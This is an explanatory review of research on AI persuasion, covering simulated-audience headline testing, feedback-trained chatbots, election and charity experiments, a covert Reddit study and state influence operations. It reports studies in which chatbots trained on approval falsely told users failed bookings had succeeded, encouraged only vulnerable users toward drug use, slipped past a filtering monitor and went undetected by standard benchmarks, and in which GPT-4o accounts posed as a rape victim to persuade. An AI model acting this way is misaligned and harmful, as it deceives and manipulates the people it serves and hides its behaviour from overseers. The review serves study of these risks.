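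The percentages are high partly because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner, and a third of the experiments had no such pair. When the trained Qwen3-8B had to pick the best headline from all those in a test, about four on average, it was right 46 percent of the time, about as often as Ye and colleagues' trained Llama model.

The untrained models also made systematic mistakes. Upworthy's readers were less likely to click on headlines with question marks, but Qwen3-8B preferred them. Opus 5.5 predicted that they would do worse but underestimated the effect by more than half. In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got a click rate of 1.20 percent, while one that said nobody calls Batman crazy and ended with "What gives?" got 0.27 percent. Both untrained models chose the Batman headline. A charity that relied on them would put too many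 questions in its subject lines, and training a writing model on their answers would make this worse.

Jung and An also review studies that found related problems. In one, simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. In another, a panel of ten invented personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single prompt about a generic reader. A review of more than 100 simulation studies concluded that models often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. In two more encouraging studies from 2026, simulated users matched the direction of past A/B test results 70 to 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to discard weak drafts before a real test, but not to replace the test when the drafts are similar.

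Training on behavior helps more with some kinds of response than others. On 200 new short videos, a trained Qwen3-8B given descriptions of the frames could tell well-liked videos from poorly liked ones 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a Sonnet without that training. For news clicks, the two were about equal once both were given the reader's earlier clicks. Neither did much better than chance at predicting which of two videos a person would watch for longer.

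The headline data also come from one publisher between 2013 and 2015, so a model trained on them may reflect tastes that have since changed. The archive is public, so it may already have been in the models' training data. Jung and An found no sign that Qwen had memorized winning headlines better than losing ones, but they did not check the Claude models.

### What the loop does to the messages

AdLlama's training did little to favor true ads over false ones, because a false claim scored as well as a true one if it got as many clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot to win users' approval would lead it to manipulate or deceive them. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, talk with users simulated by language models. The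 users gave a thumbs up or down, training made the approved answers more likely, and the process repeated.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

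Few real people would reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2 percent of users responding this way and the other 98 percent preferring sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 percent and to advise everyone else properly. It distinguished them by their background descriptions, which suggested the vulnerable users were gullible or depended on it. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

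Like a contextual bandit, the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently from others because that earned more approval. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. The difference in treatment also makes the harm hard to find, because an inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards and also checked whether standard tests would notice the problem:

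- **Safety training:** They mixed examples of safe behavior into each round. Even when these made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behavior fell only a little.
- **Filtering:** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.
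- **Standard tests:** Benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2 percent vulnerable users, the scores matched those of the original model. Safety training improved the scores without removing the behavior.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a setting closer to advertising. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the two small models on the versions that most of the audience preferred and, in the method shown below, on the audience's comments too. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for false or misleading claims.

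| Task | Writer | Win rate against its untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Likes | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Likes | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

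But the table doesn't show that lying made messages win. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest and won barely more often, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou did not test whether the audience preferred the false messages. A model that learns to write more vividly and specifically may invent details as a side effect.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off sound more exact than it was. It links a 6.3 percent increase in sales to a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 percent also comes from a win rate of 56.3 percent, not a change in sales. The 14.0 percent is the rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent in the table, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. That is a small change for one shop, but across a million pitches it would add more than 3,000 misleading ones.

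### Would real people reward the same things?

Both experiments used simulated people, which is a serious limitation. Williams and colleagues prompted some simulated users to reward harmful advice, so their results show what a model learns if such users exist, not how many there are. They reply that even a very small minority is enough for a model to learn this, and that real people do reward flattery and can't always see what a chatbot has done. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human evaluators' approval learned to convince the evaluators that wrong answers were right.

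The models El and Zou trained to write sales pitches may have learned to appeal to GPT-4o-mini rather than to shoppers, as the question-mark bias suggests could happen. El and Zou checked one case with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. So the improvement carried over, at least to what people say they would buy. In the 77,000-person study, choosing replies for persuasiveness slightly lowered their accuracy.

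Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn the heart reaction that users can add to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a reward model on past reactions and used it alongside others for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to the original chatbot or to one of two new versions, one of which gave hearts more weight than the other.

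The version that gave hearts the most weight got 28 percent more of them, or about 1.28 per 1,000 replies instead of 1. It was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also learned to say goodbye too often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.72 percent, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. The milder version got 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4 percent.

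This confirms that a model will exploit a proxy that real people supply, but not the more alarming result. A needless goodbye is not a lie, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. Two of their other findings give some cause for concern. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be lonely or dependent. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on its scores would do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

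Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness. That should prevent most of the goodbyes, because a helpfulness model can easily detect a reply that ignores the question. It would be less effective against a chatbot that steers people as subtly as the one in the booking experiment, where the filter passed replies it should have rejected.

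## Adjusting the message during a conversation

A click or a heart shows that a message worked, but not why. In a conversation, people often say what they object to, and the next message can address the objection. Suppose a supporter of the bird charity ignores an appeal because she suspects that her last gift went on salaries. The email system records only that she didn't give, and may send her the appeal about a single bird next week. A chatbot can ask what puts her off, learn of her suspicion, and reply with the charity's accounts a second later.

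The model can adjust its messages during a chat without any training. Each time the person writes, the software sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes a reply to fit. Argyle and colleagues ran their GPT-4 conversations this way. Six exchanges give a sender six rounds of feedback in perhaps 15 minutes, while a charity that emails once a week would need six weeks. The adjustments are lost when the chat ends unless the sender saves the transcript or uses it to train a reward model.

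In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, a model was defending protest on abstract principle when its "client" complained that protests block traffic and bother friends. The model switched to protest's practical effects, such as making it normal to voice certain criticisms, and the client reconsidered. This illustrates the technique but doesn't show how well it works on people.

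### Fit, information and attention

A chat could persuade better than a single message because it fits its arguments to the person, supplies more information, or holds people's attention for longer. If the extra information accounts for most of the advantage, a long and well-researched leaflet might do nearly as well.

Most experiments change all three at once. In the 77,000-person study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, but they were also much longer. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven. This suggests that chats are good at holding attention, at least among people who have agreed to take a survey.

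Argyle and colleagues came close to testing whether tailoring a conversation to each person persuades them without new information. In one version of their six-turn chats, GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own and used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique, to draw out people's own experiences and conflicting beliefs. This was often the least persuasive approach, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. When GPT-4 argued directly, the chat was about as persuasive as one generic message.

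*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chat and an essay gave the same information about sustainable behavior. Afterwards, 79 percent of the people who chatted said the behavior seemed more important to them, compared with 29 percent of those who read the essay. But 29 percent of each group said they were more likely to act. Conversation may make a subject feel important without making people act on it.

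### Voters in three countries

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

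*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. One of the researchers gives the second figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates, but the experiments didn't test this.

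The chatbots relied heavily on facts. When the researchers told them not to use any, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than the others, even though they had been instructed to be factual.

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest the same thing. *Just the facts* reports eight versions of a chat with GPT-4 meant to talk 1,297 people out of such beliefs. The chat still worked when the model informed people without trying to persuade them, and when its replies were shorter. A later version of the paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), describes these replies as roughly half the usual length. The chat failed only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. This shows that facts were necessary, but because the model was answering each person's own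 reasons for the belief, it does not show that any facts would have worked.

### Four models compared

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, doubt that banning facts isolates their effect on persuasion, because the ban may also make a model worse at conversation in general. They instead compared a plain instruction to persuade with the fact-heavy prompt that had done best in the 77,000-person study.

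In November 2025, the researchers recruited 6,157 Americans for an experiment on two policies, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. They randomly assigned some people to a control group. Each of the others discussed one of the policies with one of four models, which argued against that person's view. The table shows the net percentage-point change in the share of people supporting the policy, in the direction the chatbot argued for.

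| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Fact-heavy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The fact-heavy prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and it gave no advantage overall. A sender would have to test prompts again for each new model, and AI companies have since replaced all four of these. The estimates have standard errors of about two to five points, partly because results differed between issues and directions. Claude also came first and Grok generally last in an earlier round with 12,988 people, which used older versions of the models other than Claude.

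That earlier round compared the chatbots with campaign advertising. On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. But the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute, so their larger effect may come from length as much as from conversation.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Opinions moved further when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and less when it rebutted the person. But a chatbot that adapts may suggest the call because the person has already been persuaded, and keep rebutting because they haven't, so the correlation doesn't show that suggesting a call persuades people. A model trained to copy successful transcripts could learn the signs of success instead of the causes, which may be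 one reason that kind of training added so little in the 77,000-person study.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the other party was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

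The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
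| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten positions, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups who talked to humans.

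The debaters received eight hours of coaching from software that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have said in their place. They learned to write longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about a point, which could be due to chance.

The experiment favored AI in some ways. Humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend or a doctor might do better than a debater, and a canvasser might do better face to face.

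### What happened when the AI had to slow down

An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tested a restricted AI that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. It tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

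The restriction cut the AI's output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, and its checkable claims from about 37 to 12. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to roughly 70 percent of what it had been. Longer conversations can't explain the difference, because both versions averaged almost the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5). More information seems to help, but with sharply diminishing returns.

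People also rated the restricted AI about 12 points out of 100 lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

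I don't think this settles whether information drives persuasion, because the researchers changed the length and speed of replies together. A wait of a minute and a half may make any argument less convincing. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain the coached debaters' results. With coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase that implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice that total and persuaded no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully or answered objections more directly.

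The restriction also doesn't show how much adaptation contributes, because both versions of the AI could read what people wrote and respond to it. Testing that would require a group who received replies of the same length, with as many claims, but written to answer someone else's objections. If those replies worked just as well, responding to the individual would add little.

Making many claims may even be a substitute for working out which one will convince a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims may raise the chance of including one that the person finds convincing. If each claim independently had a 10 percent chance of being convincing, the chance of at least one convincing claim would be 72 percent with 12 claims and 98 percent with 37. Alternatively, each claim may add a little persuasive effect, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign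 of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### Small donations

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence, so Claude's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

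Claude's lead came partly from persuading more people to give, by 6 percentage points, and partly from donors giving more on average. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, so this is again evidence that relevant information persuades people.

The sums were very small, and people were giving away money they had just received. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for a typical ten-minute chat, to raise those 21 pence. A real charity wouldn't pay people to listen, but it would have to get their attention and would want gifts much larger than £1. When participants got another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

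### Adjusting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In the November 2026 study *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the software gave the model figures for how much both signals had varied since its last message. It also instructed the model to guess the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

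Before participants knew that one chatbot was adapting to them, they rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. The difference in attitude change was smaller. Across all conversations, adaptation was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the adapting chatbot and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one.

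The chatbot could write at most two sentences at a time, and its replies were about equally long with and without sensing, so more text probably doesn't explain the result. But sensing also made the chatbot blunter. The share of replies containing a question mark fell from 92 to 68 percent, and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may have responded to the firmer style rather than to how well the replies fit their state. The ordinary chatbot also wasn't told to adapt, so the experiment can't show that the signals themselves mattered. A better control would give the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

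Halfway through, the researchers told all participants about the sensing. The adapting chatbot's advantage in the ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its effect on attitudes did not clearly change. Since the disclosure always came at the same point, boredom or practice could also explain the drop. Even after the disclosure, one participant "couldn't really tell" what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

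## How much of the effect survives outside experiments

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read or chat, then usually ask their opinions within minutes. A campaign has to find its own audience, which also hears from the other side and may have weeks to forget the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and that most research measures only acceptance.

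### From a million texts to 23 votes

Suppose a campaign has a chatbot text a million voters. The number of votes it gains is

votes = people texted × share who reply × share who keep talking × persuasive effect × share left after distrust × share that lasts × share left after rival messages

| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | The campaign texts a million voters | 1,000,000 |
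| Reach | 1.7 percent reply | 17,000 |
| Attention | 15 percent of those keep talking | 2,550 |
| Persuasion | 3.9 in 100 change their vote | 99 |
| Distrust | A fifth of them discount what a campaign's bot tells them | 80 |
| Decay | 57 percent of the effect lasts until election day | 45 |
| Rival messages | The other side wins back half | 23 |

The figures for reach and attention come from one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those who answered stayed engaged for an hour or more. The economist Karthik Tadepalli reports these figures in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

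Other reply rates are mostly lower. A group supporting Chris Taylor in a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race told Wisconsin Public Radio that it sent texts from a "virtual assistant" to more than 1.1 million voters and that just over 10,000 (about 0.9 percent) responded. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives vendors' figures of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1 percent, although vendors also claim reply rates of 5 to 10 percent. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

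The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Treating 3.9 points as 3.9 votes per 100 people overstates the effect, because many small shifts won't change a vote.

The figure for decay comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants living in the country illegally should be allowed to pay lower college tuition. It raised support for that and related policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points of that increase remained five weeks later. Conversations held earlier in a campaign would probably lose more of their effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert debaters, only about 15 percent of the AI's effect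 remained after five to ten months. Using that figure instead would cut the 23 votes to 6.

The last two assumptions, about distrust and rival messages, are guesses. Most persuasion experiments test messages from only one side, so they can't show how much of the effect a reply from the other side would undo. If both campaigns text the same voters with equally good chatbots, the effects might cancel out entirely.

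The evidence is mixed on whether distrust makes AI less persuasive. In the tuition experiment, it made no difference whether Claude called itself a human or an AI. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6 points. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. That chatbot claimed to represent a campaign, and the fullest disclosure quoted its instructions, including an order to hide its goal. People may discount an AI's arguments only when they learn that it was concealing its purpose.

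A million texts could gain about 2,200 votes instead of 23 if 10 percent of voters replied, all of them kept talking, and only decay reduced the effect. At an assumed two cents per text, each vote would cost about $9 with 2,200 votes and almost $900 with 23. Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter is between these figures, so whether a chatbot is cheaper than ordinary campaigning depends mostly on how many people will talk to it.

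The calculation also assumes that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as people in a survey. Many of them probably support the candidate already, so the campaign would win fewer converts than the table suggests. Talking to supporters may still help, because people in the Harris and Trump experiment became more committed after chatting with a bot that shared their view, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

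### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Someone who controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't have to persuade them to reply. The company that runs it, or a government with power over that company, could have the chatbot slip political arguments into ordinary conversations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

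Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. When Kalla measured the share of people who supported the policy, the covert arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the conversation had an effect of 21 points.

Even the small effect of 0.034 standard deviations may not be real. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, but the effect would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

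The open and covert conversations differed in both secrecy and how much argument people saw, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding the purpose weakened the arguments. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and most people probably don't often bring up economic policy with a chatbot. This difference is useful for estimating real influence, because anyone who tampered with a chatbot would face the same wait. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

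This is still a narrow test, covering one policy over eight weeks. A chatbot might have more influence when people ask it a question directly, such as which candidate would lower their taxes, or when they know nothing about the subject.

### What 754 ads per person did

Political advertising has a similar gap between surveys and the field. Campaign consultants used to dismiss disappointing field experiments by saying the doses were too small. One pollster compared the experiments to testing the health effects of a single potato chip.

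*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a much larger dose of advertising. During the 2020 presidential campaign, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It ran 536 different ads on Facebook, Instagram and another network in five closely contested states, and randomly chose some voters to see none of them. The people it reached saw an average of 754 ads each.

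The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. Among about 2 million people whom the campaign considered persuadable, the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The ads seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The difference between those effects was statistically significant, though not by much (P = 0.036).

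Voting records don't show whom anyone voted for, so the experiment would have missed anyone who would have voted anyway but switched from Trump to Biden. Facebook also matched only about 60 percent of the targeted voters to accounts. If the ads affected only those people, the 0.7-point difference would be about 1.2 points among them. Both numbers are small for eight months of advertising, and they would still be small if a loop made the ads 50 percent more effective.

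These ads predate generative AI, and the campaign did not tailor them to individuals. They are a useful benchmark because they show how little heavy exposure can do in a presidential race, where voters already know the candidates and see many other political messages. Persuasion might be easier in a local election or on a ballot measure that few people have heard of.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

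The 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which campaigns could use language models this capable. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) cites an earlier count of more than $137 million in the run-up to the vote.

Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

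This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Many other things moved voters in 2026, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Polls would also have reflected any persuasion that happened before they were taken. The spending figures cover any ad with AI-generated material, most of which had little to do with the loop of testing and adapting messages. Bohrnsen notes that consultants and agencies still mostly controlled the budgets, wording and creative direction.

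Some campaigns did use AI for testing. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using Aaru, a platform that simulates a district's voters, to estimate how real ones might respond to an ad. Its users told Axios that it modelled local electorates well and was much faster and cheaper than polling. Their comments don't show whether the ads it favored won more votes. Simulated readers have picked the wrong headlines often enough that a campaign would be wise to check simulated voters' choices on real people.

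Chatbots that text voters came closer to the full loop. CBS News reported that they could hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters cared about. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used them. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to. NPR found that campaigns were also using voters' answers to shape later messages.

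The information in voters' replies may be worth more to a campaign than the persuasion. In the worked example, the million texts won 23 votes but also brought in 17,000 replies. If hundreds of people mention the same hospital closure, the campaign can bring it up in ads, speeches and doorstep visits. But the 1.7 percent of voters who replied are unusual, so a campaign that treated their replies as a poll would risk writing its messages for people who answer texts rather than for voters in general.

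Voters' reactions may cancel some of the savings. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports on research for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which people became significantly more distrustful of both real and fake videos when researchers added AI disclaimers. People who distrust an ad won't necessarily vote against its sponsor, but their distrust puts the ad at a disadvantage.

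### Four AI agencies with $100 a week each

The closest public trial of the whole loop came from Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics. In the fall of 2026, it set up four advertising agencies, each run by AI agents from a different developer. Each agency got $100 a week and the newsletter's archive of about 40 posts, and was asked to win subscribers through Instagram ads.

A "boss" agent read the archive and commissioned concepts, an "art director" checked the drafts against the original articles, an "artist" made the images, and a "critic" asked for revisions. The boss then divided the budget between the ads. After the ads ran, an "analyst" studied the results and the next round began. Each ad cost 14 cents to make.

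All four agencies started cautiously, splitting their money roughly evenly between three ads. Three chose to promote the same study, which tested whether AI models would help aspiring dictators, and OpenAI's poster for it did best in the first week. By the fourth week, the agencies were bringing in nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber. People had viewed the ads more than 27,000 times.

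These results show that agents can run the loop with little human help, but not that the agents learned to persuade better. The agencies made 79 pieces of ad creative and gained just over 100 subscribers, an average of little more than one per piece, which is too few to reliably tell whether an ad did well because it was good or by chance.

If the weekly total rose steadily, it went from roughly 14 subscribers to 40. That rise is too large to be due to chance alone, but better ads are only one possible explanation. Bohrnsen and his colleagues dropped the weakest agency, Kimi, after two weeks, which would lower the average cost even if the other agencies' ads had not improved. Meta's delivery system may have become better at finding people who sign up for newsletters. Interest in AI and politics may also have grown as the midterms approached. A control agency that kept running its first three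 ads for all four weeks would have helped separate these explanations.

Persuasion was also still expensive. If the agencies spent their full budgets, each subscriber cost about $14 on average. Free Systems had told them a subscriber was worth about $1, so a real business would probably have stopped spending.

Meta barred eight of the ads for violating its policies. A human team would have had to explain that record, but an automated agency can replace a rejected ad for 14 cents. An agency that uses rejections as feedback might learn to follow the rules, or to get around the reviewers.

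### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid volunteers by testing AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They had GPT-4o write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users publicly credit the comments that change their minds.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, reports that the AI's accounts performed at the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's test, which paid contractors to rate arguments like those on the forum, GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is based on how good an argument seemed to a rater, while the forum result is based on whether a user credited it with changing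 their mind.

An account can also outperform 98 percent of users and still change few minds if most users rarely change any, so its percentile doesn't measure the size of its persuasive effect. The forum attracts people who have asked for counterarguments, and they are probably easier to persuade than someone scrolling past a post about politics.

The AI's accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers could reasonably give extra weight to a survivor's account of sexual violence without knowing it was invented, so part of the accounts' success may have come from their false identities rather than their arguments. Using false identities to persuade people is manipulation by the definition used here.

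The ethical objections are serious. The users had not agreed to take part, couldn't withdraw, and might have told a fake counselor about real abuse. The forum depends on good faith, and the experiment gave its members a reason to doubt one another. After a public backlash, the researchers abandoned the study.

Linch calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't ask for consent. That realism makes the result informative but doesn't justify the method. Kalla also tested covert persuasion, but on study participants and without presenting fake victims to strangers.

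### State influence operations

Governments have fewer scruples than universities and can pay for far more accounts. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including ones run from Russia, China and Iran. Its first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2 out of 6. Tadepalli notes that many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

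Reports like these cover only the operations that a company caught, and the clumsy ones may be easier to catch. The five in the first report also used models that are now very old. But an operation must spread its message to persuade the public, and these failed to do that even though they had fluent text in any language.

Later disclosures describe more automation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles public figures and runs lifelike fake accounts. If they are accurate, these descriptions cover much of the process, from collecting facts about people to choosing what each account does next. They don't include evidence of how many people changed their minds. Cambridge Analytica's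 sales material also described an impressive system, but the regulator who examined it found mostly standard software.

Measuring the effect would require an experiment like Acronym's. A propagandist could run one privately but has little reason to publish a poor result, and outsiders can't run one without the operator's help.

### Is a small effect still a danger?

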